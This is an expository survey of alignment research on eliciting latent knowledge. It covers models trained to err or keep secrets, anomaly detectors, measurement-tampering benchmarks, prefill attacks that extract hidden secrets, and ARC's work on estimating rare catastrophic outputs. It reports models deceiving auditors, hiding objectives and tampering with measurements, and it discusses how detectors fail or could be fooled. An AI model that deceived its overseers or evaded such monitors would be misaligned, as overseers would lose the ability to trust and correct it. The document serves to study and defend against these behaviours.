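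The blog-post task comes closest to testing for knowledge that people lack. Five annotators guessed the writer's gender correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, while ICM was right about 80 per cent of the time, judged by the gender the bloggers had stated. The annotators did poorly, but nobody had arranged the posts to mislead them, and they were not confidently wrong in a direction that a planner could exploit.

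One part of ELK may also be easier with language models than with other systems. Language models learned from text, so they already connect what they know to words such as "true" and "positive", whereas the SmartVault's predictor learned from video and might have no such connection. Burns saw the same gap as a serious worry for future language models, which might have knowledge that they never connect to a statement in English. Also, none of the models in these experiments was trying to hide anything from a probe.

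A closer test requires a model that knows an answer, people who would get it wrong, and an experimenter who can check it. Mallen and colleagues built an artificial version in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt.

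## Experiments on models trained to give wrong answers

To evaluate a method for ELK, researchers need to know what a model knows and when its answers contradict that knowledge. They cannot reliably establish either in an ordinary model, so they take questions with known answers, train a model to answer some of them wrongly according to a fixed rule, and check whether the method recovers the right answers or at least flags the wrong ones.

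### A faulty rule for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the University of Washington, trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to apply a plausible but faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a proposed sum is right. Bob's rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so for 34 + 25 the model accepts 59 when the prompt mentions Alice but only 69 when it mentions Bob. In other tasks, Bob's rule is that the largest city in a region is its capital, or that a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

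The researchers made 12 such tasks and trained eight base models on each separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The base models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

They then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The correct labels for Alice's prompts match both the true answer and the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either, just as training on easy questions could produce either of ELK's two reporters. The two answers differ only on Bob's prompts, so the results there show which one the probe learned.

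In the middle layers of the networks, the probes mostly still gave the true answer for Bob, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. In real use, a developer would not have the correct answers for Bob's prompts, and so could not use them to choose a layer. Mallen and colleagues therefore fixed a rule in advance. For each probing method, they used the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing, on questions like those it had trained on, reached 95 per cent of the best layer's.

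They reported how much of the lost truth a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Each term is an AUROC. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct labels for Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

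The best method was logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier to labelled examples, applied to contrast pairs. The unsupervised CCS recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, which is how its inventors intended it to be used. Mallen and colleagues concluded that such methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. However, they found that CCS rarely learned to follow the model's output, and thought that a supervised method with the same tendency might work better than either.

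Results varied widely between tasks. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap on reviews and 40 per cent on science questions. On two tasks, capitals and book authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and the ceiling were too close for the percentage recovered to be very informative.

Mallen and colleagues suggest using such probes to detect insecure code written by models. A model trained on code that includes some insecure examples might write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles them. A probe trained on code that people had checked might flag the same weaknesses in code too complicated for them to check. The probe could be useful even if it were no more accurate than a human reviewer, provided that it made different mistakes.

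### Whether the detectors noticed more than a name

Mallen and colleagues also used these models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, with only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. They collected the probes' outputs from every layer for each question, then measured how far a new question's outputs lay from the normal pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, and almost perfectly on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat the two differently.

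Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a weakness in this test. Every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. They replaced the pair of names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the reference set. With the same detector and model, the extra names improved results only on modular addition, and often made them much worse on the other tasks.

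They tried many detectors on two models of similar size. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.53 |
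| Is the review positive? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors scored 1 or close to it. On the other tasks, the detectors performed near chance on Llama. This is partly because Llama had not learned to apply the faulty rule reliably to the questions about hemispheres and implication, which left little for a detector to find. But it had learned the rule for populations and reviews, and the detectors failed there too.

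One result favours the theory. Bob's rule sometimes happens to give the right answer, so the model produces its usual output for an unusual reason, which is the case mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect. On Mistral, a detector that looked for outliers among the activations scored 0.84 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.81 where they disagree, so it did not depend on a visibly wrong answer.

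The researchers also built detectors that come closer to examining the reasons for a model's answer. These estimate how much removing each part of the network's contribution would change the answer. On Mistral they scored 0.85, the same as the plain activation method, and on Llama they scored 0.73, against 0.76 for the activation method. An earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* from EleutherAI had also reported that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

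Most of the activation-based detectors drew nearly the same distinctions. Their performance depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two groups of names. They detected that the model was in a different state, which is only a crude substitute for the formal explanations in Christiano's version.

Detectors did better when researchers could train them on unlabelled test questions alongside the trusted ones. On Mistral, the best average rose from 0.85 to 0.94. This method suits a developer who can tolerate some failures and learn from them. It helps less when the first failure would be a catastrophe, because the detector has to catch it before anyone has collected similar cases.

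An AUROC of 0.85 would still mean many false alarms. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC that catches 95 per cent of anomalies also flags about 57 per cent of normal inputs. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would still flag about a quarter of them.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* called the results on Llama discouraging. Llama had a lower average error on the tasks than Mistral, but its activations separated the two groups of names less clearly. Johnston and colleagues thought it worth testing whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor, which a comparison of two models cannot settle. They concluded that simple detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and tests closer to the real task.

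### Tampering with several measurements

In 2023, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, put the SmartVault into code. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short Python programs in which a list contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the program, and three measurements then give the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector has altered two of the measuring functions, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond after the robber takes it and leaves an equally hard rock.

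The researchers call this a fake positive, and they use "real positive" for cases where the diamond is really there. They built three more tasks with the same structure.

| Task | What the measurements are | What people want to know | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Is the diamond still there? | 350 million |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on a company's bank balance | Did the AI in the story make its profit? | 1.4 billion |
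| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did a particular condition trigger the rewriting? | 7 billion |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Is the program correct? | 2 billion |

A method gets a small trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some are false and nobody has marked which. It has to rank real positives above fake ones. The most successful approach on most of the tasks relied on tampering that only partly works:

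1. Train a model to predict all the measurements, including the false ones.
2. Collect the untrusted cases where the measurements contradict each other. Somebody has probably tampered with these.
3. Train a probe to distinguish them from the trusted cases, using the model's activations.
4. Apply the probe to cases where every measurement is positive, and reject those that resemble the failed attempts.

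On the diamond task, this probe had an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, which only learned to recognise positive cases from outside the trusted set, scored 0.91, and a third method scored 0.89. All three beat simply training on the trusted set.

It is less clear how close the techniques came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique came close to it on this task and in another that four did. On the stories, the probe was almost perfect, and every other method scored far below it in the detailed results. Some simple methods did worse than chance because they gave higher scores to the stories in which the AI had deceived the auditor. On function correctness, the task most like one that developers already face, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

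Roger and colleagues attribute the pattern to failed attempts at tampering, which the probe can learn from and which occur in the vault and the stories but not in the other two tasks. Christiano, who helped devise the probe for failed attempts, later hoped that ARC's own plan could exploit the same fragility of deception. The results support the idea that failed tampering leaves usable evidence, but only where the researchers had arranged for attempts to fail. The diamond test also left out cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These cases made up half of the data that the researchers generated.

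Redwood's researchers described tampering as a special case of ELK, and as their best guess at its most important and tractable part, in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Their later post *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* also treated it as a special case of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and argued that tampering detection was more likely to work than a general solution to that problem. A reader who reviewed the work under *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection* objected that people cannot build several robust, independent measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. If so, the method covers only a small part of ELK even if it works perfectly.

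### Models that keep a secret

A quirky model gives a wrong answer to a question. A second line of experiments trains models to use a fact while denying that they know it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it, as in the party game Taboo. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Both questioning the model and reading its activations revealed the word in this test.

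A few months later Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two models with harder secrets. One, with 70 billion parameters, follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but refuses to decode it for the user. The instruction might be to reply in Polish or in capital letters. The other, with 9 billion parameters, gives advice that suits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

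A smaller language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. The researchers compared what it achieved with different kinds of help:

- Some methods only feed text to the model. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Alternatively, the model writes the user's next message, because its training to conceal the secret applied mainly to its own replies.
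- Others read activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would be most likely to produce if its computation ended there. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many separate features that people can often interpret.

When the model answered ordinary questions, the auditor was more successful in most settings with information from the model's activations than with the reply alone. The same readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, gave almost no help, which suggests that the information came from the secret and not from the question.

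When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the text-based attacks worked best. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the secret was the coded instruction or the user's gender. Reading activations also helped in those two settings, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at that moment. These results suggest that auditors should read activations while the model is doing work that requires the knowledge.

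Direct questioning almost never extracted the Taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to training that had strongly suppressed that particular English word. Adding a request for the word in another language made the attacks noticeably more effective.

The auditing game came from work on a model with a hidden objective. Cywiński and colleagues credit Marks and others with training a model to pursue and conceal such an objective, and with the idea of letting a model write the user's side of a conversation. A hidden objective is harder to find than a secret word because the auditor does not know what to look for and cannot guess from a short list. In the secret-keeping tests, the auditor knew what kind of secret the model had, and when the secret was the user's gender, there were only two possible answers.

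*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows, whereas other researchers train a separate network to interpret activations. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies what leaks into the writing of commercial models that are given a secret word and told to conceal it. This avoids the artificial step of training a secret into a model, but the researchers can use only the models' output text. *MechELK* (2026) returns to quirky models but describes 1,200 factual questions and models that answer incorrectly. The original had 12 tasks with a separate faulty rule for each, so scores on the two versions may not be comparable.

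The next table lists the main results. AUROC and the auditor's success rate measure different things, so each figure can be judged fairly only against its baseline in the last column.

| Design | Size of model | Method | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues: errors for Bob | 410 million to 12 billion | Probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | AUROC 0.79 | Floor 0.53, ceiling 0.87 |
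| Mallen and colleagues: errors for Bob | 410 million to 12 billion | Distance from normal probe outputs | AUROC 0.95 | Guessing 0.5 |
| Johnston and colleagues: errors for 16 names | 7 and 8 billion | Outliers among activations | AUROC 0.85 and 0.76 | Guessing 0.5 |
| Roger and colleagues: false readings in a vault | 350 million | Probe for failed tampering | AUROC 0.93 | Training on trusted cases alone did worse |
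| Cywiński and colleagues: coded instruction | 70 billion | Prefill attack | Success above 90% | Reading the reply alone did worse |
| Cywiński and colleagues: user's gender | 9 billion | Prefill attack | Success above 90% | Guessing 50% |

### Why a trained-in error may be easier to read

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that a detector picks up without finding any knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, for which they had trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret whatever the model was doing, so methods that read activations looked unrealistically good on the Taboo model. When they retrained both models with ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret, those methods became less effective.

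The way researchers install a fault also affects how easy it is to find. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap, compared with 76 per cent for LoRA on the same models. Varying the wording of the prompts reduced recovery more. On Mistral, average recovery across all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when the prompts came in ten or more styles, and returned to 61 per cent when every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct.

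These secrets and errors each come from a single round of training on examples, whereas a commercial model goes through several stages, including reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Cywiński and colleagues expect that a secret that develops during such training might spread over more of the network and be harder to extract. But a deliberately trained secret can be harder to extract in some ways, because the researchers trained their models to resist direct questions, while a model that picked up a fact by accident might state it when asked.

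The models in Redwood's tasks predicted tampering that people had written into the data. They did not plan it themselves, and nobody rewarded them for evading a detector. Roger and colleagues recommended training a system that has an incentive to tamper, then using the detector's output to train the system not to. That would be a much harder test, because the system might learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

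None of these experiments includes a fact that people could not find out for themselves. Mallen and colleagues called a question about a city hard if the city was small, and a sum hard if the smaller of its two numbers was large. They acknowledged that they could not use questions that experts cannot answer, because they would have had no correct answers to score against. Experiments on quirky models therefore do not test a predictor whose concepts differ from people's.

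## Experiments on predicting a network's behaviour without sampling it

Tests on quirky models need questions whose answers the experimenters already know. In ARC's own experiments, the question is how often a network gives a particular output on random inputs, which anyone with enough computing power can check. Researchers find the true frequency by running the network billions of times, then test how close an algorithm can come to it with a tiny fraction of that computation.

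Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output on one input in a million. About 99 times in 100, a sample of 10,000 random inputs will produce no dangerous outputs, and the estimated probability will be zero. Otherwise, the sample will probably produce one, and the estimate will be one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

Such rare outputs matter because a company may run a model on far more inputs after deployment than in training. A change in the inputs can also make them common, as when people write prompts to get around a chatbot's safety training.

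### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this problem of estimating how often a model produces a rare output low probability estimation (LPE). They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The rare output was one chosen token as the model's top prediction. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code or Spanish words.

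To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling would produce a token at the bottom of the range in about one attempt in 15,000. The estimate of such a token's true probability rests on roughly four examples, so it is uncertain.

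Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a changed distribution and corrects for the change. Suppose the rare output appears exactly when a text ends in one particular word, which happens once in a million texts. The researcher changes the distribution so that the word ends half of the texts, and counts each hit as 0.000002, the ratio of the word's old probability to its new one. About half of the draws are hits, so a handful of runs gives an average close to the correct value of one in a million.

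The other two methods run the model on ordinary texts, record its internal state just before the output, and extrapolate to states too rare to have turned up. They do not search for inputs that produce the event.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | Raises the probability of each token that tends to favour the target | Best on the smaller models |
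| Importance sampling by a random walk | Moves from text to text by replacing tokens, with a bias towards texts that favour the target | Best on the larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part | Third |
| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

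The random walk can find outputs that depend on a combination of input tokens, such as a token the model predicts only when the last two tokens of the text are the same. This probably explains its advantage on larger models. The third method relies on the presumption of independence from ARC's theory. It treats the two parts of each state as independent, so it can recombine 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

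Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high gets a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. The formula is undefined for estimates of zero, which were common, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the other tokens' known probabilities. A developer facing an unknown probability would have no such answers to fit, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in practice. The ranking is probably sound. The researchers finalised all four methods while working on four kinds of text, and the other four kinds gave qualitatively the same results.

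The methods that search for examples performed better, but Wu and Hilton remained more interested in those that do not. An importance sampler must find an input that produces the rare output. Nobody can do this for a scrambling function such as SHA-256, although the probability of any given output is easy to estimate. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate would also give developers a new way to make an event rarer, whereas training it to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad cases and training on them, which they already do.

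Their best extrapolation method still falls far short of the kind of explanation ARC wants. When Hilton presented the work in *Low probability estimation*, an audience member asked in what sense the method looked inside the model, since it seemed to use only the outputs. Hilton answered that it uses the final hidden layer, and agreed that the methods ARC hoped for would make much more use of the earlier layers.

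### Choosing the inputs and defining the catastrophe

In his talk, Hilton imagined a model that keeps checking whether the year is 2032 and behaves well as long as the answer is no. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably detect that the rest of the article didn't fit. With a good estimator, testers could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and hope that a tiny fraction of the resulting articles would pass as genuine, instead of having to produce one convincing forgery.

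An estimator could then use the model's structure. Suppose the model misbehaves only when three checks all succeed, each succeeds on one article in a million, and they are independent. The chance that all three succeed is one in 10¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center uses the same figures in *Competing with sampling* and points out that sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find such a case. Someone who knows about the three checks can measure each one separately with about three million runs.

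One listener asked why a probability estimated on a distribution that the testers made up should apply to the inputs a model will meet. Hilton replied that training on deliberately difficult cases has the same weakness, because somebody still has to think of plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a very good answer. Another listener thought that real threats would involve long interactions rather than a single bad input. Hilton agreed and said the method would have to handle a model that writes many steps, runs Python code and reads the results, which he called "scarily ambitious".

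The testers also have to define a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton note that a test for deceptive alignment needs a definition so strict that no model could meet it by accident, because otherwise harmless mistakes would trigger the test. ARC's plan in 2025 still relied on a catastrophe detector, as it had when Matolcsi worked there, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it. This is the same problem as the fake diamond, with an AI judge in place of the vault's owner, and even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would not solve it.

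The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would train the model so that the detector stays silent for the usual reason, and would also treat silence for an unusual reason as a catastrophe. Matolcsi objected that ARC could not trace a detector's output back into the model. The 2025 formulation answers this only in theory, by treating the model and the detector as a single computation whose average output the estimator has to find.

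### The matching sampling principle

After searching for examples had beaten extrapolation, ARC went back to simpler networks and set itself a more exact target. Its matching sampling principle (MSP) is a conjecture about every kind of network. In the first version, there is an estimator for each kind, and for each setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than the weights themselves, up to a constant factor. Given both, the estimator has to

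1. finish in about the time it takes to run the network N times;
2. have a squared error no larger than one would expect from averaging N random runs;
3. be mechanistic.

The last condition has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must not rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,048,576 possible cases, and the default estimate of its output is 0. If the output is 1 in each of 100 cases tested, a sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the default of 0 for untested cases unless there is a reason to change it. To reach 1 without testing every case, it would need an argument that the output is always 1.

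ARC's researchers say they can classify nearly every case they meet, but Hilton acknowledged in *Low probability estimation* that outsiders can't yet check these classifications. An outsider who thought he had refuted the principle might therefore end up arguing about what "mechanistic" means.

The Alignment Research Center uses a logic circuit with 100 inputs to illustrate why such an estimator should keep up with sampling. A simple argument gives an estimate that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent, and about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The difference might arise because two parts of the circuit share an input, in which case the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then include the fact that the other inputs are irrelevant,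 and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

ARC soon found a flaw in the first version. The explanation could simply contain the answer, and the estimator would read it out. In the revised version, the network takes a second input, the context, and the estimator must be accurate on average over random contexts. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, too many for the explanation to list, so it must contain information about how the network works. ARC does not require accuracy on every context, because a context could encode a program with a structure that the explanation does not cover.

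An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a further revision, called "train and explain", adds a second algorithm that follows the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same time as the training takes. This would double the compute needed for training. The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. If the training procedure tried many networks and kept an unlucky one, the second algorithm can observe that but may have no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the claim without proof.

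### From one neuron to a deeper network

For a single neuron, an exact answer requires no sampling. A ReLU neuron, the most common textbook type, passes on its input if it is positive and gives 0 otherwise. Suppose the input follows a bell curve with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) s. Half the time the output is 0. In the other half it averages s × √(2/π), about 0.80s. The overall mean is half of that:

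mean output = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.40s.

To get within one per cent of this number by sampling, one would typically need more than 20,000 runs.

The next layer is harder, because its inputs are no longer independent bell curves. Suppose x is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two neurons compute A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x). A neuron in the next layer computes D = ReLU(A + B − 1). The true mean of D is 0.167, but treating A and B as independent bell curves gives a far higher answer.

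| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated mean of D |
|---|---|
| The mean and variance of A and of B | 0.238 |
| Also that B is 0 whenever A is positive | 0.153 |
| Also that A + B is lopsided, with a long upper tail | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The second row adds the covariance of A and B, −0.159, which gives A + B its correct spread. The distribution of A + B is not a bell curve, so the third row adds a measure of its skew.

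These corrections are the first in a series of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, and they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation, which ARC proposed in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. At each neuron, it replaces the ReLU with the first few terms of a polynomial series chosen to fit best around that neuron's mean and spread. The final step gives an estimate of the output's mean.

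A researcher has to choose the highest order of cumulant, K, to compute. For a layer of 256 neurons, the second-order table has 65,536 entries, the third-order table about 17 million, and the fourth-order table about 4.3 billion.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) showed that stopping at order K does not work. In a wide network with random weights, the covariance between two different neurons is small, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the width, so leaving out its higher powers does little harm. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink with width, so leaving out its higher powers causes an error that remains however wide the network is. The researchers therefore separately calculate the terms in which one neuron appears several times. When they removed this adjustment and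 a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Wide networks with random weights

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu and colleagues drew an MLP's weights at random and estimated its average output on random inputs without running it. They compared the estimates with the average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs.

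For networks of fixed depth, they also proved that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same precision, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and applies only when the required precision is fine enough. In the experiments, which used ReLU neurons, the advantage depended strongly on depth.

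| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions of the algorithm against sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exact |
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Going from four layers to eight would multiply this limit by 4 when K is 2 and by 16 when K is 4. Sampling does not get worse with depth, so at any given width it will outperform the present algorithm once the network is deep enough. The researchers believe a better algorithm could avoid the problem but have not found one.

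These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. They also excluded from the count some redundant operations that their code performs but a better program would skip. The mathematical advantage is real, but the published code should not be expected to save time yet.

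Rare events gave the most encouraging result for safety. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether its input is greater than 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, or roughly two in a million, with a relative error of under 30 per cent. With the same computation, the typical error of sampling is about ten times the probability itself, which is worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm kept outperforming every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. In its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center claims only that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this.

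This result reverses the 2024 ranking, in which the methods that search for examples did best. But the 2024 experiment used trained language models, while this one used networks with random weights, which compute nothing useful and have no structure to discover beyond the way their layers are connected.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. Ordinary training measures the loss on samples, so an extremely rare and extremely harmful event may never affect the weights. An estimate calculated from the weights could account for such an event before it happens. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using the estimated loss and no samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random.

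### Random products and the first trained weights

ARC first tried to match sampling on a problem in geometry, before moving on to MLPs. The problem was to estimate the chance that, given k random directions, another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the chance that a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons outputs only zeros.

With one direction, the answer is 1/2. With two at right angles it is 1/4, and with two 60 degrees apart it is 1/3. With many directions, every pair is slightly off a right angle, and the small differences add up. ARC's algorithm writes the answer as the average of a product of k factors, each 0 or 1. It multiplies in one factor at a time and after each step replaces the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The maximum degree depends on how many samples the algorithm has to compete with.

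According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the same approach also estimates how often a random logic formula is true and the permanent of a grid filled at random with +1s and −1s. ARC has since described these as examples of a general method for estimating the averages of random products. The directions, formulas and grids all have to be random. If a learning algorithm chose the k directions to minimise a loss, ARC doesn't know whether the method can be made to work, or whether the method would then need an explanation.

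ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. After training, the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest, so cumulant propagation could leave out the most important ones. ARC's alternative describes the network as a polynomial in its inputs and includes tables of the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from these tables. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for other cases.

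### Tiny trained networks that resist explanation

Deeper trained networks have been much harder to predict without sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, so even the largest is at least a million times smaller than a typical language model. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not fully understood the next largest on which it has spent substantial effort, which has 432.

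Other researchers have looked for full explanations of networks that do modular addition or check whether brackets match. ARC does not think the field is close to fully explaining the networks in ARC's collection, at least by its own demanding standard. It argues in *AlgZoo* that anyone who hopes to explain models with billions of parameters probably first has to make it easy to explain networks with a few hundred. This doesn't strictly follow, since an automatic method might handle large and small networks alike, but no such method exists. Failure to explain a network with 432 parameters is also hard to blame on a lack of computing power.

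### A public contest on depth

In June 2026 ARC launched a competition to address its algorithm's weakness on deep networks. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, asked contestants to estimate the average output of random MLPs of width 256 with eight hidden layers, within a fixed limit on computation. At that depth, ARC's algorithm had started to do worse than sampling. The challenge, hosted on the contest platform AIcrowd, opened with a warm-up round. ARC promised at least $100,000 in total for later rounds, in which it expected to change the width or depth.

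Unlike the 2022 contest, this one has a measurable goal. One prize goes to the best-performing submission, and another to the algorithmic idea that ARC likes best. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although Hilton and colleagues strongly expect the best method not to sample at all. If a sampling method won in successive rounds, that would cast some doubt on the matching sampling principle, at least at this depth.

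ARC also encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked. It wanted to find out whether the models can make progress on its core problems now that a score measures success, but was unsure how much it would learn from a strong program written mostly by a model. It warned that a program could cheat by altering the counter that records its arithmetic, and made contestants responsible for preventing this.

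### The pipeline of June 2026

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center described how these pieces are supposed to fit together. Developers would watch a model's training, turn the structure they notice into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until that rate is acceptably low. These parts are at very different stages of development.

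| Part of the plan | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice structure as training adds it to the weights | No working method |
| Turn the structure into advice for the estimator | ARC's best guess is a form of compression |
| Estimate the network's behaviour from its weights | Works for wide, fairly shallow MLPs with random weights |
| Describe the inputs that the model will meet in use | ARC has a list of technical questions but has spent very little time on them |
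| Estimate the probability of a catastrophe | Works for a simple threshold on the output of random networks |
| Train the model against the estimate | Demonstrated on a network of width 8 |
| Define what counts as a good outcome | The part that Winer considers the most neglected |
| Detect good results with unusual causes | On hold |

ARC compares the overall task to a proof by induction, in which one proves the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are part of the first case because training starts with random weights. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much more difficult, would be an algorithm that updates the advice a little each time training updates the weights.

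The advice could be a different, more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained network looks like a typical random draw from it. The existing kind of estimator might then work again. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is enough as it stands. If a network begins by putting its own weights through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, the structure that matters is in the function's output, and a compact description of the weights may not capture it.

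The row about inputs concerns the empirical regularities that Matolcsi had raised, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, which cannot be calculated. Winer of the Alignment Research Center accepts this and proposes to learn such facts by ordinary sampling, while still analysing the model mechanistically. Unlike facts about the outside world, the model's weights have been heavily optimised to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

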